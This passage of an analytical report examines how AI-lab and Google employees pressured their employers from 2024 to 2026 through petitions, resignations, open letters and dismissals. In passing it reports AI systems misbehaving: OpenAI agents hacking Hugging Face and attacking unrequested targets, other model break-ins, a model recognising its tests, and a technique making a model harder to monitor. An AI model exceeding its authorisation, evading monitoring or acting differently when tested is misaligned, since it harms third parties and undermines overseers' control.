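| Google, classified work, 2026 | Reject all of it | 600, later 1,000 | 0.3–0.6% | Not public | Signed | No concession |
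| DeepMind union, 2026 | Leave US and Israeli military contracts; allow ethical refusals | Membership not public | Unknown | Several contracts | Declined recognition | Ballot pending |

### Why later campaigns won less

The size of the contracts fits the prediction that cheap concessions are easier to win. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while The Next Web puts the market for classified AI in 2026 at tens of billions. OpenAI could satisfy some of its critics and keep its contract, but Google's employees demanded that it reject all classified work, which would have meant giving up that business. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, if the 2018 principles did contribute to Google's withdrawal from a $10 billion bid.

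Government pressure probably made Google's refusal firmer in 2026. After the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, Google had to consider whether it would be punished the same way. Turner points out that Google was also exposed to government antitrust cases. But this pressure came too late to explain the dismissals in 2024 or the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025. It also doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had obtained from the Pentagon two months earlier.

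The job market for ordinary engineers has become much worse. Technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since the start of 2025, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' leverage. Fear of losing their jobs could help explain why a smaller share of staff signed in 2026, and why a third of the early signers of the April letter wanted to remain anonymous. It can't explain why the most sought-after researchers didn't do more, since they could easily have found other jobs.

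Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Altman made a similar argument to OpenAI staff, warning that xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. A willing competitor makes refusal seem futile and more commercially costly. But Google gave up Maven even though Palantir was willing to take it over.

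After Maven, Google also made organising harder. Laura Nolan said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter against it. Turner had to find potential supporters by noting who reacted to his messages with a heart. By then Google had also withdrawn the promise that employees could have held it to.

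The growing value of defence work and Google's experience with protest explain the whole period better than government pressure does, but there are too few cases to separate their effects. Employees also became less of a threat to the company. At least 12 people resigned over Maven, while only three are publicly known to have left Google over its military work in 2026, when its workforce was twice as large.

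### The case against a staff veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government should have the final say over how it uses technology. Emil Michael, the official who led its talks with Anthropic, has argued this, according to a person familiar with the talks cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On this view, the government should decide because voters can remove it, whereas they have no control over a company's employees. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, Fortune (2026) reported. The officials who hesitated over Google also had the practical concern that the armed forces can't easily plan around a supplier that may withdraw after a staff protest.

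OpenAI argues that people defending the United States should have the best tools available. Google has said it is proud to support national security and that it weighs the benefits of government contracts against their risks. It also agrees that the military should not use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Companies can also argue that petitions don't necessarily represent their staff. The April signers made up fewer than 1 percent of Google's employees, and they would have been deciding for everyone else if they had been able to block the contract.

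The employees' best reply is that a promise to obey the law does little to resolve their concerns when the law lets agencies buy Americans' personal data and analyse it with AI. Google also can't verify what happens on a classified network. Some people with military experience partly agree. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven during the 2018 protests, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than he had for Google's in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). However, he was defending limits set by a company rather than a veto for its staff.

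The right to refuse individual projects, which DeepMind's organisers want, would avoid some of these objections. Google could still sell its technology and the government could still decide how to use it, but Google would have to find employees willing to do the work. It could reassign the tasks if only a few employees refused, but if most of the specialists on a project refused, they could delay or stop it.

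## Public resignations and disclosures, 2024 to 2026

An employee can resign or publish a document alone, without the hundreds of signatures a petition needs. The clearest success of this kind came in May 2024, when former OpenAI employees and a journalist got the company to drop part of its standard exit contract within a week.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which resemble shares, but holders could sell them only at events the company organised. Many employees earned more from the units than from their salaries. The paperwork they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. Few people thought much about this requirement, because a general release is usually just a promise not to sue.

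*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. The agreement barred people who signed it from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales, so people who had already signed still worried about offending it.

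Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the nearly $2 million he stood to lose was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could talk about it.

Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI told Piper that evening that it would not take units from people who refused to sign. Former employees said this would be a big change, and Piper presumed that anger among current staff had prompted it. On Saturday Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. The following Wednesday Vox published company documents containing the threat to take back equity, some of which senior executives, including Altman, had signed. On Thursday, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release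 them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Altman said in OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's units. The LessWrong post argues that the relevant question was whether the company had threatened to. Bargaining theory supports the post's argument, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and nearly everyone who left had signed.

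OpenAI had several reasons to give way quickly. Changing the contract took almost no time and had almost no effect on revenue. All its employees held units, so the clause worried even those with no interest in AI safety, and recruits could read about it too. The terms were also legally doubtful, and the company could end most of the damage by dropping them.

Kokotajlo's case shows that executives may quickly correct an easily fixed fault once the public knows about it. It provides little evidence about whether they yield to a threat to disclose, because he did not offer to stay quiet in return for a better contract.

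The dispute also changed contracts at Anthropic, a competitor. The company told Habryka, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, though never with vested equity at stake. It said it had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. No Anthropic employee is known to have made threats to get this change, but the company was recruiting people who had just read about OpenAI's contracts.

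### Sutskever and Leike

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week that the exit agreements became public. They had led its superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Sutskever left without criticising the company and said he was confident it would build safe AI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A member of the team told TechCrunch that the company often refused the team's requests for computing power. Altman and Brockman replied publicly but made no new commitment on computing power.

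OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other groups. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning. On the same day, OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, and said it had started training its next leading model. The committee may have been a response to the resignations. It became more independent when Altman left it in September 2024, and it can now halt a release. But it did not restore the team or provide the computing power Leike had asked for.

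Leike and Sutskever were among the best-known safety researchers, and Sutskever was a co-founder, yet they obtained less than Kokotajlo did. Leike wanted resources that other teams at OpenAI also wanted, whereas the company could drop the non-disparagement clause without affecting model training. OpenAI could also immediately announce a replacement for each of them. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether the safety staff had ever had any power. One thought that OpenAI had created the team for show and that its members were already powerless when they left. Another thought that a safety faction had secured the team through an internal compromise, then lost its influence after the failed attempt to remove Altman. The second account fits better with the company's large public promise in 2023, but on either account the resignations came too late to be used as a threat.

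### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Former OpenAI employees almost immediately used their new freedom to speak publicly. On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

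They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it valued debate. It had conceded most of the first request before the letter appeared, and it published its whistleblowing policy later that year. No frontier lab appears to have accepted all four requests. The last would have been the largest concession, because it would have let an employee decide that internal channels had failed and go to a newspaper without breaking the rules.

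The letter probably had more effect on legislators. California's SB 53 partly addressed the signers' complaint that whistleblower law doesn't cover dangers that aren't illegal, and the bill in Congress would go further. It is hard to say how much credit the signers deserve, because a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had included whistleblower protections before they wrote the letter.

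In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. Either term could break the SEC's rule against impeding reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. No public penalty appears to have followed. The SEC's fine against Monolith Resources for similar terms was small, so even a successful case might have cost OpenAI very little. But the complainants also sent their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned Altman about the agreements in August 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

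### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days later she explained why in The New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and Hitzig feared that a company dependent on advertising would eventually exploit what it knew. She suggested alternatives, such as charging business customers more to pay for free access, or giving an independent body binding control over how conversations are used. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements, saying that it would label them and that they would not influence answers.

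Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left on the same day with a letter that spread widely on X. He warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and wrote about how hard it was for people and organisations to act on their values. He made no specific accusations against Anthropic and no demands of it, so the company had nothing to concede.

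Hitzig made specific proposals, but dropping advertising would have meant losing a major new source of revenue, and OpenAI had already built the product. The essay might have made it riskier for OpenAI to go further, since any later misuse of conversations would confirm a published warning.

### Jacob Coxon

The resignation with by far the largest audience came on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote seven posts on X accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of readers was much smaller.

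Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, and switched from training models to safety research a week before resigning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had worked there for four months. He is the researcher mentioned earlier who left two months before his first shares would have vested.

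He did not disclose any secret documents or broken rules. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. His posts were therefore hard to dismiss as a grievance, but they also gave Anthropic no specific fault to correct.

Colleagues who kept their jobs then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70 percent unless governments or the labs acted. Julie Steele of OpenAI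 called for a slowdown, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", The Irish Times reports.

These endorsements may have worried executives more than the resignation did. A company can play down the views of someone who stayed for four months more easily than those of its own head of alignment science, and executives also had to wonder who might leave next.

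### What the executives did

Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

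Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. It would let the evaluators publish their findings without editorial control, and could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, this step lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down, and the other two steps depend on other parties.

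Amodei did not mention Coxon in the essay, but said elsewhere, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

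Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see the day training starts. In its share prospectus of 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new products on 22 September and 9 November. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it gives no sign that they punished the company for it.

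### Whether Coxon made a difference

Several of the things people credit to Coxon had begun before he resigned.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hassabis says he would support a pause if every company and country joined |
| June | Anthropic pledges to slow down if all its rivals do |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 lab employees sign a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development |
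| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic take steps to pause training while they investigate what their models did |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay to pre-training |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay and the 14-day rule |

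Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Both reasons predate the resignation. Coxon also said the Hugging Face hack had increased his fears, so he and Amodei may have been reacting to the same event.

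The executives had not suddenly changed their views. Shapira's *Special Report* quotes Hassabis as saying in January that he would probably advocate a pause if everyone else paused. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. In September, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

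Executives may also have had commercial reasons to support a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when its chief executive proposed limiting it. The leading company loses less from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up does. This can't explain why Altman, whose company had fallen behind, also agreed.

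Political pressure is harder to separate from Coxon's influence, because he caused some of it. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, whose politics are very different, were among those who called for investigations after he resigned. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic also disclosed another break-in by its models that week, which would have drawn criticism even if Coxon had stayed.

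The best evidence that Coxon had an effect comes from inside the labs. Staff had been discussing their fears since July, and in the days after his posts some urged top executives to pause. Amodei then published within four days. He may already have had a draft, and Coxon may have persuaded him to publish it sooner or to make the commitment on evaluators unconditional. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell without dated drafts or internal messages.

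Coxon seems more likely to have affected when the executives spoke, and how many people listened, than what they believed. The evaluators' access is a concession in the strict sense, because it changes what the company does. Before the second essay, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Coxon had suggested that work on improving models pause temporarily. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. It first disclosed the delay almost seven weeks after Coxon resigned, and there is no public sign that anyone had threatened to leave over it.

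OpenAI's conduct in the summer is another reason to be cautious about statements. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how the company stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was very good at hacking. Astra's testers then said they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because it often recognised the tests. OpenAI released it anyway, and on 28 August it began training a more powerful model.

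### The dispute over leaving or staying

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or call for different conditions. Yoshua Bengio (2026) went further in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI and has trained many of the people who now work at the labs. He conceded that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He also thought that people inside deceive themselves, as he had when he minimised the danger for years because he loved his own research.

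In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the case for working at a lab, arguing that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If several companies can build powerful systems, it matters a great deal how carefully each one trains and tests them, and whether it will hold a model back.

Scott Alexander, who also proposed that lab staff organise, wrote the most discussed argument against mass resignations. He calls the position he opposes SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It holds that worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop, whether or not their rivals do. Alexander's first choice is a pause that all governments and companies join, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies. But he thinks a universal pause will probably fail and that people should prepare for that. In his fallback, Plan C,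 careful companies stay ahead of careless ones and use their lead to make a powerful system safe before anyone else can release a dangerous one.

SURA would damage this plan, because only people who take the danger seriously will answer a call to quit. Most of the resignations would therefore come from the careful labs. In a later reply to critics, which Pace quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander compares such a call to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace responds with the analogy of a safety company that starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

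Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but argues that the world can need both plans without everyone having to work on both. A company that lost all its cautious staff would be worse, yet a few more resignations might help even Plan C by making the danger more widely understood. Mowshowitz is unsure of the net effect, but expects it to be good if people don't take the idea to extremes.

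Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander criticized too weak a version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one lab stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume training if no other company follows. The lab would give up less this way than by quitting the race. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

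Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to the same thing as open nationalism about AI. In his view, supporters of both believe that they are the good ones and must therefore develop advanced AI first, and if every group that trusts itself acts on this rule, everyone races. Scott Alexander replies that he wants a bargain too, and objects only to surrendering when bargaining has failed.

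### The moral question and the question of leverage

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether it is wrong to help build something you think might kill everyone. A researcher who is sure it is wrong should leave, even if the lab quickly replaces them and nothing else changes. The other question is whether an employee does more to change what the lab does by leaving or by staying. Someone can have great influence by staying in a job they should not have taken.

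In the bargaining model, the moral conviction that makes a threat to quit believable can also make it useless. An employee who will leave unless the company abandons the AI race is asking for more than the company will give up to keep almost anyone. The company gains nothing by offering a smaller concession, such as an extra safety test, because the employee would still leave. A colleague with less demanding principles, who would stay if the lab ran the test, has more leverage. Publicly committing to quit whatever happens therefore weakens a person's bargaining position, although it may still persuade voters or legislators.

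Employees who stay also have limited leverage. Buck Shlegeris imagines ten worried people at a careless lab who keep their jobs by asking for little. One commenter doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and Shlegeris's side agreed that some of them would need unusual energy and political skill. Another commenter thought that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless managers work at it. The ten might therefore not learn about a dangerous decision in time to object.

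Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He thinks staying matters less at Anthropic, where many others would try to put sensible precautions in place. If he is right, a safety researcher does the most good at the lab least likely to listen, and is easiest to spare at the lab whose leaders a resignation would embarrass most. This would have been an argument for Coxon to resign from Anthropic rather than from a more careless competitor.

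People who move between labs can use both exit and voice. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He claims those companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This story credits his company with improving its rivals, so he has an obvious interest in telling it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other employers about what recruits want. Even so, Amodei's account is rare testimony from a chief executive that individual job decisions change what labs do. The candidates have this effect by giving a specific reason that a competitor can act on, which Sharma did not do.

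Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and it offers the researchers he urged to leave the labs another place to work. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. If half of $200 million went to salaries, LawZero could pay 100 researchers $500,000 a year for two years. That is far less than the most sought-after people earn at the labs, but enough for many who would leave on principle. Even researchers who turn down the offer could benefit, because having another job available makes their threats to resign more believable.

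## Reputation and access inside the labs, and dismissals

Employees can put pressure on executives without resigning or going public, because they work with the executives every day and because recruits, officials and outside researchers listen to employees. Two cases at OpenAI ended very differently. On 30 September 2026, The New York Times reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a planned $25 million political donation after staff objected to the group receiving it. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were well known outside the company.

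### The donation to Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) puts the group's spending against Bores, who narrowly lost, at about $8.2 million.

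OpenAI says it gave Leading the Future nothing, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting the group up. Many people in Washington thought the group's views were OpenAI's. Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, quotes a policy strategist who told OpenAI employees that congressional offices would say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wanted. Employees who favoured regulation were therefore losing credibility over a donation they had no part in.

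At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff were also disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

OpenAI responded on 1 June. Lovely reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a blog post before the company published it as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also criticised astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Some employees were relieved. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show the post to congressional staff.

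OpenAI conceded nothing in the post and left out Lehane's part in creating the group. In May the head of Build American AI, a non-profit in the same network, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. Lovely argues in Obsolete that OpenAI would gain from distancing itself from the group even if it convinced only its own employees, because they would stop feeling responsible for what the group did.

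Ten days after the post, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more. He never announced this publicly. It came out in September because The New York Times obtained the message.

By July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this. The total is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future, but Fearn suggests that the donors' job titles may matter more than the amount they gave. The press reported the donations a month after Brockman's message, so the publicity can't have caused his decision.

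### Why Brockman stopped giving

According to a summary of Lovely's account in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees warned management that the political spending was harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic.

This is a mild form of the threat to quit. No employee is publicly known to have said they would resign over the donation, and a warning that colleagues might leave sounds like advice rather than an ultimatum. The warning was also credible, because OpenAI had been losing engineers to Anthropic for some time. Backing down cost the company no revenue and saved Brockman $25 million. Because staff had complained internally, he could do it privately, without appearing to surrender to a public demand.

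Staff pressure was one of several possible reasons. Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would come in the first quarter of 2026. It hadn't arrived by the end of March, so Brockman may have been hesitating before employees met Lehane. In May he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The group was also getting bad publicity that month, after WIRED reported that Build American AI's campaign was offering influencers money to present Chinese AI as a threat.

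Several people outside the company have claimed some credit. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that progressives had worked to make the group toxic and that "the pressure is working", Common Dreams reports. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Some of the outside pressure came too late to explain a decision made in June. About 100 Democratic campaign staff urged their party in a letter to refuse the group's money, but Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, dates the letter to September.

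Brockman's message is the best evidence that employees mattered, since executives seldom name unhappy staff as a reason for changing course. But he was writing to those staff, and may have wanted to please them with a decision he had made for other reasons.

The donation would have equaled about a third of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of June. Withholding it was a real concession, but the group could still operate without it. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found in October that Leading the Future was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. Brockman had also left open future donations, telling staff only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

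### OpenAI's support for state laws

The timing in Illinois gives some support to the employees' claim that they helped change OpenAI's position on state regulation. Within weeks of their complaints about the liability bill, OpenAI stopped supporting it and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that requires outside audits of AI developers. OpenAI later backed an independent auditing bill in California, though only "at the 11th hour", according to Curi.

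OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its technology. That explains its later support for audits better than its change of position in Illinois. The Hugging Face hack gave the company a strong new reason to accept outside checks, but it had endorsed SB 315 before it disclosed the hack in July.

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* offers another explanation. Lehane wanted national rules that suited the industry, but Congress was deadlocked, so he began to lobby state by state, an approach he called "reverse federalism". If several large states passed similar laws, Congress might copy them. This explains why OpenAI was working with state legislators, but not why it dropped a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits and backed one that would subject it to audits.

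Leading the Future and Build American AI became friendlier to state laws at about the same time, although OpenAI's researchers had no authority over either. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed. The two groups may have been following OpenAI, or all three may have been responding to the same shift in public opinion.

Staff probably helped end OpenAI's support for the liability bill. They are less likely to have given the company the idea of working through the states, which suited Lehane's plans anyway. Internal messages like those about the donation could settle how much staff contributed, but none about the Illinois bills have become public.

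Employees can object only to lobbying they know about. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes an example at Anthropic in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The company had quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. The bill would also have required the federal government to prove an imminent risk to a single court before halting a training run. Wiblin complains that the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the draft leaked and was heavily criticized online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

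### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown at that time.

The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from that evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

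The signers were trying to persuade a government and were not using leverage over the labs. They demanded nothing from their employers and threatened nothing, and some of the executives who might have refused them signed too. The companies also had reasons of their own to agree, because no lab wants to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would hold every company to the same standard.

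Many people signed partly because the request was modest. Mowshowitz points out that signers had to want governments to be ready for a slowdown, but did not have to think one was needed yet or endorse any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, objected that the wording played down that risk. The public would have learned more about what some signers believed from a blunter letter, but fewer senior people would have signed it.

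The letter may still have given employees some leverage later. It showed them how many colleagues, including senior ones, shared their concern, which could draw in people who would act only if enough others did. When employees urged executives to pause in September, they could cite a position their companies had already endorsed. But the signers had not promised to do anything if the government ignored them, and President Trump rejected a slowdown that month.

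### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang, a programme manager on its safety team, coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three sent to OpenAI afterwards. Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour.

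All three had considerable access. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, which had been allowed to examine the company's records of the Hugging Face hack. Scripps News reports that Balesni also worked on that investigation and was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. They had criticised the company openly. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

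On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's model Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI suspected a leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff called in three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

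OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

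The researchers say that OpenAI gave them three different explanations and put none of them in writing:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.
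- Wang heard that she had opened an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

On 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a four-page letter to the company's leaders. They denied being the source for the article about Astra. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak thinks the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

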